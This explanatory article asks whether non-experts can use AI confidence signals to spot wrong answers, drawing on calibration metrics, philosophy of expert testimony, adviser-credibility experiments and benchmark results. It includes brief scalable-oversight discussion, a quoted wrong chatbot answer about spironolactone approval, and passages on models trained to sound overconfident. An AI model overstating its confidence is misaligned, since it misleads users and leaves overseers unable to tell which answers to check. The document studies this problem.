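# Can non-experts use an AI's uncertainty signals to catch errors they cannot verify?

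## What an uncertainty signal can tell someone who cannot check the answer

An uncertainty signal is anything an AI system shows about how likely its answer is to be wrong, such as a percentage, a verbal hedge, highlighted text or a refusal to answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write a false answer as fluently as a true one, and researchers have proposed these signals as a guard against such mistakes. Experts can also use their own knowledge, as when a pharmacist recognises a wrong statement about a familiar drug, though even they will not always catch the error. A non-expert, meaning someone who doesn't know enough about the subject to tell whether an answer is right, may have little to go on besides the signal.

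People who supervise AI systems face the same difficulty once the systems know more than they do. Methods for supervising such systems are called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe supervisors who have access to a capable but untrustworthy AI and "no straightforward way to be certain" that any of their decisions are correct. Researchers study this situation through sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts score the result, and through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides. Honest reporting of uncertainty would be a simpler tool than debate. If an AI reliably marked its doubtful answers, its supervisors would at least know where to look for errors.

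### A chatbot's answer about a drug

Patients who use AI for health information already face a small version of this problem. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% of American adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. Of those who had used it for health in the past 30 days, 46% wanted to understand a medication's side effects, according to the nonprofit West Health. In an earlier KFF poll, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them. Yet nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to Yam's (2026) report for the Pew Research Center, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. These findings are consistent, because a patient can find an explanation helpful without knowing whether it is true.

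*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people with no medical occupation saw a chatbot's answer to the question of whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug spironolactone for acne. The answer, generated by OpenAI's small and now dated model gpt-4o-mini, was yes. It included an explanation that the drug lowers androgen levels and so reduces the skin's oil production, and the phrase "formal approval by regulatory authorities". Some participants also saw a bar labeled "Uncertainty: 55.0%" under the text.

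The chatbot's answer is wrong. *Spironolactone for Acne* (Ershadi and Barbieri, 2025) explains that doctors prescribe spironolactone for acne off label, meaning for a use the regulator has not approved. One of the four sources listed under the answer had "off-label use" in its title, which was a good clue for anyone who knew the term.

Taken literally, an uncertainty of 55% means the answer is more likely wrong than right, which makes "no" the better bet for the patient's yes-or-no question. But a single figure is weak evidence. Other wrong answers in the same experiment had uncertainties of 42%, 75% and 87%, while right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. The wrong answer at 42%, which called blood clots a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella, therefore looked safer than the right answer at 52%.

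A general impression of how accurate chatbots are would not help a patient much either, because accuracy depends on the type of question, and the patient would have to know which type theirs was. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reported that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini gave highly accurate but only moderately complete answers about cancer drugs. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* reported that all three chatbots did poorly on several categories of drug questions in Thai, including medicines for children and the availability of dosage forms. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, described a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

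### Kinds of signal

The bar in the spironolactone case showed one score for the whole answer, which the researchers got by asking the model to state a number. Villavicencio and colleagues showed other participants the same answer with more detailed signals. One version broke the answer into a central claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own percentage. Another shaded individual words in red, with a deeper shade for words the model had given a lower probability as it wrote. Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its replies as a sign of uncertainty.

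These methods measure different things. The probability a model assigns to a word can differ from the probability that the claim is true. A model may split probability between two synonyms when the fact is not in doubt, or assign high probability to a false date. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that users care about how likely the output is to be correct, which word probabilities may not capture.

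Chatbots can also express uncertainty in words. Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") with impersonal ones ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Words are less precise than numbers, but people often find them more intuitive, and even experts misread numerical expressions of uncertainty. Refusal is the bluntest signal, and when a chatbot sometimes refuses, the answers it does give seem more trustworthy. That inference is unreliable, because when researchers in the cancer-drug tests asked Gemini each question three times in identical words, it occasionally refused once or twice and answered the rest.

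### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To judge an uncertainty signal, a researcher needs many answers and the ground truth, meaning the correct answer to each question, which is known to the experimenter but hidden from the person judging. A signal is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

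Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

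A calibrated uncertainty signal can show people where errors are concentrated, even if they cannot check any of the answers. For example, a calibrated AI answers 200 questions with two options each, giving 140 answers at 95% confidence and 60 at 60%. Of the 140 confident answers, 133 are right and 7 are wrong. Of the 60 doubtful ones, 36 are right and 24 are wrong. The doubtful answers therefore contain 24 of the 31 errors, though they make up less than a third of the total.

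Now take a second AI that gives the same 200 answers but attaches 84.5% confidence to every one. It too is calibrated, with zero calibration error, because 169 of the 200 answers are right. But its signal is useless for finding errors because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Its AUC is therefore 0.5, against 0.78 for the first AI. Its Brier score is also worse, at 0.131 against 0.105. Someone told that an AI is "well calibrated" therefore also needs to know its discrimination, which is how well its signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

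### What the signal is worth without knowledge

A person working alone cannot do better than the AI, even if they know which 60 answers are doubtful. The table gives the results of several ways to treat the doubtful answers, all of which accept the 140 confident answers.

| Treatment of the 60 doubtful answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 169 of 200 | 84.5% |
| Flip a coin | 163 of 200, on average | 81.5% |
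| Choose the opposite option | 157 of 200 | 78.5% |
| Ask an expert who is right on 90% of them | 187 of 200 | 93.5% |
| Leave them unanswered | 133 of 140 | 95% of those answered |

Doubtful answers are still right more often than not. If 36 of 60 doubtful answers are right, reversing each one on a coin flip would, on average, fix 12 errors and spoil 18 right answers. When a calibrated AI picks the option it rates as more likely on a two-option question, its confidence is always at least 50%, so a person with no other information about the answer does best by following the AI every time.

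Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Kim and colleagues analyse their results this way, separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. By that count, the person who follows the AI throughout overrelies 31 times, even though no other policy open to them would produce more right answers. Overreliance in an experiment therefore describes outcomes and does not by itself prove that anyone used the signal badly. Kim and colleagues also note that agreement with the AI is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a participant might have reached the same answer without it.

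The signal becomes useful when the person can do something other than act on a doubtful answer, such as abstain. Suppose acting on a right answer gains one point, acting on a wrong one loses five, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. Acting on all 200 answers then yields 169 minus 155, or 14 points, while acting only on the 140 confident ones yields 133 minus 35, or 98. The break-even confidence is five in six, about 83%. A person with the flat AI sees 84.5% confidence on every answer, so they act on all of them and end with 14 points. The value of abstaining depends on the stakes, though. If a wrong answer lost only one point, acting on the doubtful answers would still be worthwhile.

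The other possibility is to consult a second source. Any independent source that is right on more than 60% of the doubtful questions improves the total, and the expert in the table raises it by nine percentage points. With the flat AI, the person would have to choose 60 questions for the expert at random, which would raise the total to only about 86%. Confidence-based routing accepts the AI's answer when confidence is high and sends the question to a person when confidence is low. If the expert alone would also score 90% on all 200 questions, then the combined score of 93.5% shows complementarity, which means that people and AI together do better than either alone. Of the 13 remaining errors, the expert makes six, and the other seven are in the confident group, which no one checks.

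### Suspecting, rejecting and replacing

"Catching an error" can mean at least three things: suspecting an answer, rejecting it as wrong, or replacing it with the right one. Suspecting an answer only takes a reason to think it less reliable than others, and this is where an uncertainty signal helps most directly. In the example, the signal flags 60 answers, and a person who rejected them all would reject 36 correct ones.

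Rejecting an answer tells a person which one to choose instead only when there are two options. If a calibrated AI gives its answer to a four-option question a 40% chance of being right, that answer is probably wrong, so rejecting it is sound. But if the other three options are equally likely, each has a 20% chance, so a person who has to choose one should still choose the AI's answer.

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects, read a model's explanations of its answers to hard multiple-choice questions. They estimated the chance that each answer was right and then gave their own. When their answer differed from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. In the cases where the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling its right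 answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate.

Suspicion may be enough for the acne patient if it leads to a call to a pharmacist. Rejecting the answer without knowing more is also risky. A patient who correctly concludes that the FDA has not approved spironolactone for acne might then infer that the drug does not work, but Ershadi and Barbieri judge it effective for women and probably underused.

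### Three conditions

The 200-question example relied on many assumptions. Whether uncertainty signals help people using real systems depends on three conditions, each of which needs its own evidence.

The signal has to track errors, but it doesn't have to be perfectly calibrated. An AI that said 98% and 80% instead of 95% and 60% would be overconfident, but it would still flag the same 60 questions. The problem arises when confidence stays high on wrong answers. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that language models remained highly confident, and failed to abstain, when the clinical information they needed was missing. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reviews earlier work that found models less accurate in English when they used words of certainty, the reverse of what a reader would assume.

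People also have to notice the signal, treat 60% differently from 95%, and respond sensibly, which in the example means abstaining or asking someone instead of guessing. A patient who takes 95% for a guarantee, or who learns to ignore the bar because it is always there, gets no benefit from the signal's good discrimination.

The last condition is that the signal stays accurate even when there is pressure to overstate confidence. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and Steyvers and colleagues hypothesise that this training favours overly convincing explanations. Suppose the AI in the example also showed 95% on its 60 doubtful answers. The user would see 95% on all 200 answers and expect about 10 errors, but there would still be 31. A non-expert could not discover this without the ground truth.

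## How non-experts judge human experts

People relied on advisers they could not check long before chatbots. A patient can rarely tell whether a cardiologist's diagnosis is right, and a juror did not see the accident a witness describes. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to believe such advisers, and psychologists have tested which ones people believe. Some of the experiments study overconfident advisers, and overconfidence is also the failure that non-expert users of AI would find hardest to notice.

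### Why deferring can be rational

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can have good reason to believe a claim without having evidence for it. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, without having done the research that would show it. Hardwig does have good reason to think that other people have done that research. This is a reason to trust the researchers, but it doesn't add to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which is equally strong whether or not Hardwig has heard of it.

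Hardwig argues that laypeople can rationally believe an expert when they have not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. His reason is that otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. Experts are in the same position outside their own specialism. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

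Hardwig also concludes, more strongly, that a layperson who has found an expert ought not to make up their own mind. They may object, but they must let the expert decide whether the objection is good. The arithmetic of the 200 questions gave a similar result, since a person with no other information did best by following the AI every time. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if they have reason to think the expert has a stake in the matter, is lying or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, the layperson can ask other experts who is best. If the best experts also disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or accept that their choice has no rational basis.

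This assumes that laypeople can recognise an expert. Hardwig concedes that asking the right questions exposes only the more obvious quacks, and that a patient who suspects a doctor is incompetent would generally need a doctor's knowledge to confirm it.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), also a philosopher, is more hopeful about recognising expertise. *Experts* describes a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. The novice lacks the experts' reasons but may still have reasons to think that one of them knows more. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Someone using a chatbot usually has only one adviser, but the same kinds of evidence bear on whether to believe it.

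Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can still watch how the experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other never does, that is some sign that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Bower, Han and colleagues examined wording as a cue in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (2024). A chatbot's fluency is an even weaker sign, since its right and wrong answers are equally fluent. It also has no opponent to expose a weak argument unless someone sets up a debate.

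Agreement among experts looks like better evidence, but Goldman shows with some probability theory that it can be worthless. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. How far this should move the novice depends on how much likelier X is to believe H when it is true than when it is false. If expert Y believes H too, the novice should multiply that ratio by a second one:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

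Suppose X believes 80% of true claims like H and 20% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. A novice who started at even odds should be 80% confident in H after learning that X believes it. If Y is equally good and reached the same view independently, the second ratio is also 4, and the novice should be about 94% confident. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, or if there are a thousand such followers, provided that each is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

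Developers sometimes treat agreement among a model's repeated replies as a sign of certainty, but a model that has learned a false date may give it every time. Agreement is evidence that the model is right only if its replies agree more often when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers can measure but a user cannot. Models from different companies are also not fully independent if they learned from the same text.

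Goldman reports John Pollock's suggestion that a novice who knows of no link between two experts may assume by default that their opinions are independent, in which case the number of experts who agree does matter. Goldman replied that independence is a poor default, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, and novices can know this. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who chose a leader carefully, because that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable, even if the follower then copies every mistake. Goldman's reply to Pollock still seems right for repeated answers from one model, because the user knows that they have a common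 origin.

Credentials are another form of agreement among experts, because experts award them. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a score on an exam or benchmark. These scores are useful because the examiners knew the correct answers and the user does not. But a score is an average, and a chatbot's accuracy varies with the type of question.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot's user may know that its developer wants to keep customers. That is a reason for general caution, but it does not help the user tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

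Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can't mark an expert's past answers without knowing the right ones, but Goldman points out that a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell afterwards that it works. If an adviser keeps getting such things right, and each question had many possible answers, luck becomes an implausible explanation.

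People can check an AI in the same way when they follow its instructions for fixing an appliance. They can't check many medical answers this way, because a patient who takes a drug and feels well has not learned whether the chatbot understated a rare risk. Developers also replace their models often, so the track record a user has seen with one version may not hold for the next.

### Where a statement of doubt fits

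Goldman's list of five sources of evidence, which he does not present as complete, leaves out an expert's own statement of doubt. The five sources mainly help a novice choose between advisers, whereas a statement of doubt helps the novice decide which of one adviser's answers to trust. The statement also comes from someone who knows more than the novice. By Hardwig's reasoning, a patient who defers to a doctor about a diagnosis should also defer to the doctor's judgment that it is only 60% likely.

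The patient would still need a reason to believe the 60%. The best reason would be a record of how often the doctor's 60% and 95% judgments had each proved correct. A hospital might be able to compile that record, but a patient usually cannot. Without it, the patient has to presume that doctors who sound sure usually have good reason to be. That presumption is reasonable up to a point, because confidence and accuracy often go together in people, though sometimes only weakly. But it also makes it easy for an adviser to gain influence by sounding sure.

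### Preferring the overconfident adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise in value. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three of the paper's experiments.

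This preference hurts them if they act on the numbers. If stocks rise 70% of the time, an adviser who says 70% for each has a Brier score of 0.21. One who says 90% has a worse score of 0.25, the same as an adviser who says 50% every time.

Price and Stone explain the preference by a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Their second and third experiments supported this, since the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were. In the third, it also affected how many correct judgments the students thought each adviser had made. Confidence therefore seems able to affect how people perceive an adviser's track record, so the record may not correct the heuristic.

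### Confident witnesses who make a mistake

Other experiments found that people can lose credibility by being confident and wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) studied how people judge witnesses. In one scenario, described in The Psychologist, a confident and an unconfident witness gave evidence about a car accident, and participants at first found the confident one more credible. Once participants learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

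Both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake, so accuracy alone cannot explain the reversal. Participants seem to have reasoned that the confident witness did not know when to be sure. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney again found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness seemed credible. They think people presume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about how well it matches accuracy. Using such evidence may take some maturity. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found badly calibrated informants less credible, but children aged five and six did not.

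The participants could not check the testimony about the accident, but they could learn something about the witness from a mistake on another subject. Chatbot users can run a similar test by asking about things they already know. The test is fair only if the chatbot's confidence is about as reliable on those subjects as on the ones where they need help. The participants also had help that chatbot users lack, because the experimenters pointed out the mistake.

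### When accuracy is hidden or costs something to check

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether people penalise overconfidence only when they can see outcomes. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. They could then revise their estimate after hearing from an adviser who, they were told, had seen a full-body picture. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. The researchers varied accuracy separately from confidence, so an adviser was either right on all five photographs or wrong on all five by at least two ranges.

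People penalised overconfidence when they could see it. The 184 participants in the first study learned the true weight after each of these photographs. On a five-point credibility scale, they rated confident advisers higher than unconfident ones if the advisers were accurate (4.00 versus 3.67), but lower if they were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

Overconfident advisers lost reputation, but they were not significantly less persuasive than unconfident advisers who were just as wrong. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as how far a participant moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who guessed 140 pounds, heard 160 and settled on 155 would score 0.75. Accurate advisers averaged 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, but confidence made no significant difference in either group.

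The second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied access to feedback on the adviser's accuracy. One group got the feedback free, another got none, and a third could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, half the most they could earn on a photograph. The table gives the average persuasion score for each type of adviser.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
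|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The differences in the last two rows are statistically significant, but the one in the first row is not. With no feedback, participants moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's estimate, and they followed wrong advice as readily as right advice (0.79 against 0.77). They also rated confident advisers as more credible (3.54 against 3.20), though well below the 4.41 that the free-feedback group gave a confident adviser who was always right. People without feedback were therefore somewhat wary in their ratings but not in their estimates, which is a reason to distrust surveys that only ask users how much they trust an AI.

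The group that had to pay is probably closest to ordinary life, where checking is possible but takes time or money. Only 44% of them ever bought feedback. They bought it less often when the adviser was confident, an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 for an unconfident adviser. This is a sensible way to use an uncertainty signal on a limited budget if confidence tracks accuracy, but if the adviser is overconfident, people check least where errors are hardest to notice. Among those who never bought feedback, confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42), while among buyers there was no difference. Because participants chose whether to buy, the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with.

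The participants without feedback had some reason to act as they did. They had no way to know that the researchers had separated confidence from accuracy, and the two often go together outside the laboratory. An adviser who really had a 30% chance of naming the right range out of 14 would also have been worth listening to, since a random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

The advisers' errors were also unusually easy to see. An adviser who claimed 95% confidence and was right that often would be wrong five times in a row about three times in ten million. Real overconfidence is usually milder. An adviser who claims 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time would get five out of five right about a third of the time, and a person who saw those five outcomes would have no evidence of overconfidence.

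The experiments suggest, with some qualification, that people need to see outcomes before they penalise overconfidence. But seeing outcomes may not be enough. Sah and colleagues note that Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they had information about past accuracy. They suspect the results differed because comparing a series of percentages with a series of stock prices takes more effort than holding one glaring mistake against a witness.

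### Which expressions of doubt people accept

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that how people judge an adviser who admits doubt depends on how the adviser expresses it. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice before forecasting an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another.

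Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that when participants had to choose between advisers, most leaned towards those who included uncertainty. But people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser used the word "probably". This may be because people accept uncertainty about the world but dislike signs that the adviser lacks knowledge.

That distinction makes it risky to apply the result to AI. Participants were forecasting events that nobody could be sure of, so an adviser who said 70% could sound well informed. But whether the FDA has approved a drug for acne is already settled, so a chatbot that gives a 55% uncertainty about it is expressing doubt about its own knowledge, which is closer to saying "not sure".

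*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that advisers can look more expert if they lower their average confidence but vary it more between predictions. This is encouraging for honest reporting, because confidence has to vary to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But advisers can easily fake variation, and without knowing the outcomes, nobody could tell a useful pattern from a random one.

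The same work found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. These traits are not identical, but the conflicting results make it hard to conclude that careful thinkers avoid the confidence heuristic.

### Teachers who could check the mark

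In all of these experiments, the adviser was a person, or participants thought so. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, compared how people treat the same error when they believe a person made it and when they believe an AI did. They showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, and told them that either another teacher or an AI system had assigned it. The teachers could then revise the score.

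According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 working teachers in Greece took part, and each saw an exercise in their own subject. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right, so the fair mark was eight, but the suggested mark was five. In the lenient version, the student had one answer right, so the fair mark was two, but the suggested mark was again five. The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark remained from the fair one.

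When the score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger, in relative terms, under the AI label. If teachers who thought a colleague had graded the work left the student one mark short on average, those who thought an AI had graded it would leave the student about 1.2 marks short. For lenient scores, The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports no statistically significant difference between the labels, so the teachers did not simply defer to machines. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the result by saying that people read strictness from an AI as competence. If so, strictness had much the same effect as confidence in the earlier experiments, making the adviser look competent whether or not it was right.

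These teachers were experts who could have worked out the fair mark themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people can have the knowledge to catch an AI's error and not use it. It does not show how non-experts would behave, since they could not have reliably corrected the mark under either label and might trust an AI more or less than the teachers did.

Monash Business School also reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The researchers could not assign those traits at random, so it is unclear whether any of them causes teachers to defer. They also did not test showing a confidence figure with the grade, so we don't know whether a low figure would have prompted more teachers to count the right answers.

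## Measurements of how well AI confidence tracks AI errors

A confidence figure next to the suggested mark could have helped the Greek teachers only if it tended to be lower for wrong marks than for right ones. Whether an AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong depends on how researchers obtain the confidence figure and, even more, on which questions they ask the AI.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

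At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Of all the measures of confidence, these probabilities take the least extra computation, because the model already computes them to write. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use the probability of the token "B", and for a longer answer they can average the probabilities of its tokens. This average can mislead when a model reasons at length before it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. In one of their tests, the average separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.36.

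A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. The model generates the percentage token by token, like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its own answer in a second request and asked how likely it is to be true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced an early version in 2022 that used the probability of the token "True". People still often use their paper's title, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, to summarize the field, but the models they tested are long obsolete.

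Researchers can also put the same question to a model several times and count how many replies agree. Simple counting treats "1932" and "It opened in 1932" as different answers unless someone writes a rule to match them. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by first grouping replies that mean the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of replies in group i, the entropy is

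H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model gives ten replies about the year a bridge opened, and seven mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1923. The entropy is about 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed, so higher entropy means more uncertainty.

| Method | Extra cost | What a chatbot user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none, but needs access that many companies do not give | Nothing, unless the developer displays them |
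| Stated percentage | A few more words | The number, if they ask for it |
| P(True) | One more request | The number, if they ask a follow-up question |
| Agreement | Several more answers | Only what they find by repeating the question in new chats |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers, plus the grouping | Nothing, unless the developer displays it |

The stated percentage is therefore the one signal that any user can get from any chatbot, and most recent measurements use it.

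### Comparing the signals on trivia

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues compared three of these signals on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026). They tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, two current models from different companies. They checked the errors by hand and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. Of the remaining 99 questions, DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet eight.

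The stated percentage had a very high AUC, 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. P(True) was about as good, at 0.920 and 0.959. Agreement with three further answers was the most expensive signal and the worst, at 0.765 and 0.790. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. This is Goldman's problem of followers who copy their leader. A user who asks again in a new chat may therefore become more confident in a false answer.

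The confidence an AI reports also depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in two other ways, one of which was to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong. Confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% line, so someone who acted only on answers above 80% would have treated those answers differently because of the phrasing.

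Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the exact AUCs deserve little weight, but the gap between stated confidence and agreement is large and appears in both models. In a second test, DeepSeek wrote 100 factual claims about 20 people and gave a confidence for each. Only five claims contradicted Wikipedia. Average confidence was lower on those five (83%) than on the claims Wikipedia supported (92%), but a reader who saw 83% would be unlikely to suspect an error.

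### Questions that most people cannot check

Anyone can look up the answer to a trivia question, so two harder tests come closer to the situation of a non-expert who cannot verify an answer. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that are meant to be hard to answer with a web search, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions from many academic fields. GPQA is usually scored on accuracy alone, which doesn't measure whether the model was less confident in its wrong answers. HLE's official scoring also measures calibration, using the confidence that the model states with each answer.

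*HLE-Verified* (2026) reports HLE results for leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, before and after a team of reviewers corrected faulty questions and answer keys. The calibration error runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the typical gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
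|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 40 | 47% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 45 | 43% | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 56 | 48% | 49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 73 | 29% | 63 |

Some of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer key, which make a model look overconfident when it gives a right answer with 95% confidence. On the corrected questions alone, the calibration error of Opus 4.6 fell from 59 to 27, but the remaining calibration errors are still very large. The reviewers also marked 689 questions "uncertain" because they could not establish whether the questions and answers were valid, so even specialists sometimes lack the ground truth needed to measure calibration on questions this difficult.

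The poor results on HLE fit the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists have found in people, in which overconfidence grows as questions get harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy, so it falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

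Michael and colleagues had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. US life tables supply the real probability, so there is no risk of errors in an answer key. For the one-year range, which was the hardest, the models stated an average probability of 34% when the real figure was 10%.

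The older chat models barely lowered their confidence as the task got harder. In Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.037 on this task against 0.150 for the chat models. For DeepSeek-R1, overconfidence hardly grew with difficulty. This task is a favourable case, though, because a one-year window is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year one. The difficulty of a question about chemistry or law may be much less obvious to a model.

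Whether an AI is overconfident depends on how hard the question is for the AI, so it is not always overconfident on questions a non-expert cannot check. A question about drug approval can be impossible for a patient to answer but easy for a model. To judge the model's confidence, as with its accuracy, the patient would have to know whether the question was hard for the model.

Results for newer models vary just as much. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in the summer of 2026. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while some models available a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, the same model stated about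 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit, but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

A model's confidence can also look good on average but be a weak signal of which answers are wrong. In the portrait test, even the best of the newer models were only 12.4 points more confident on right answers than on wrong ones. For most of the older models the difference was near zero, as it was for the flat AI in the 200-question example.

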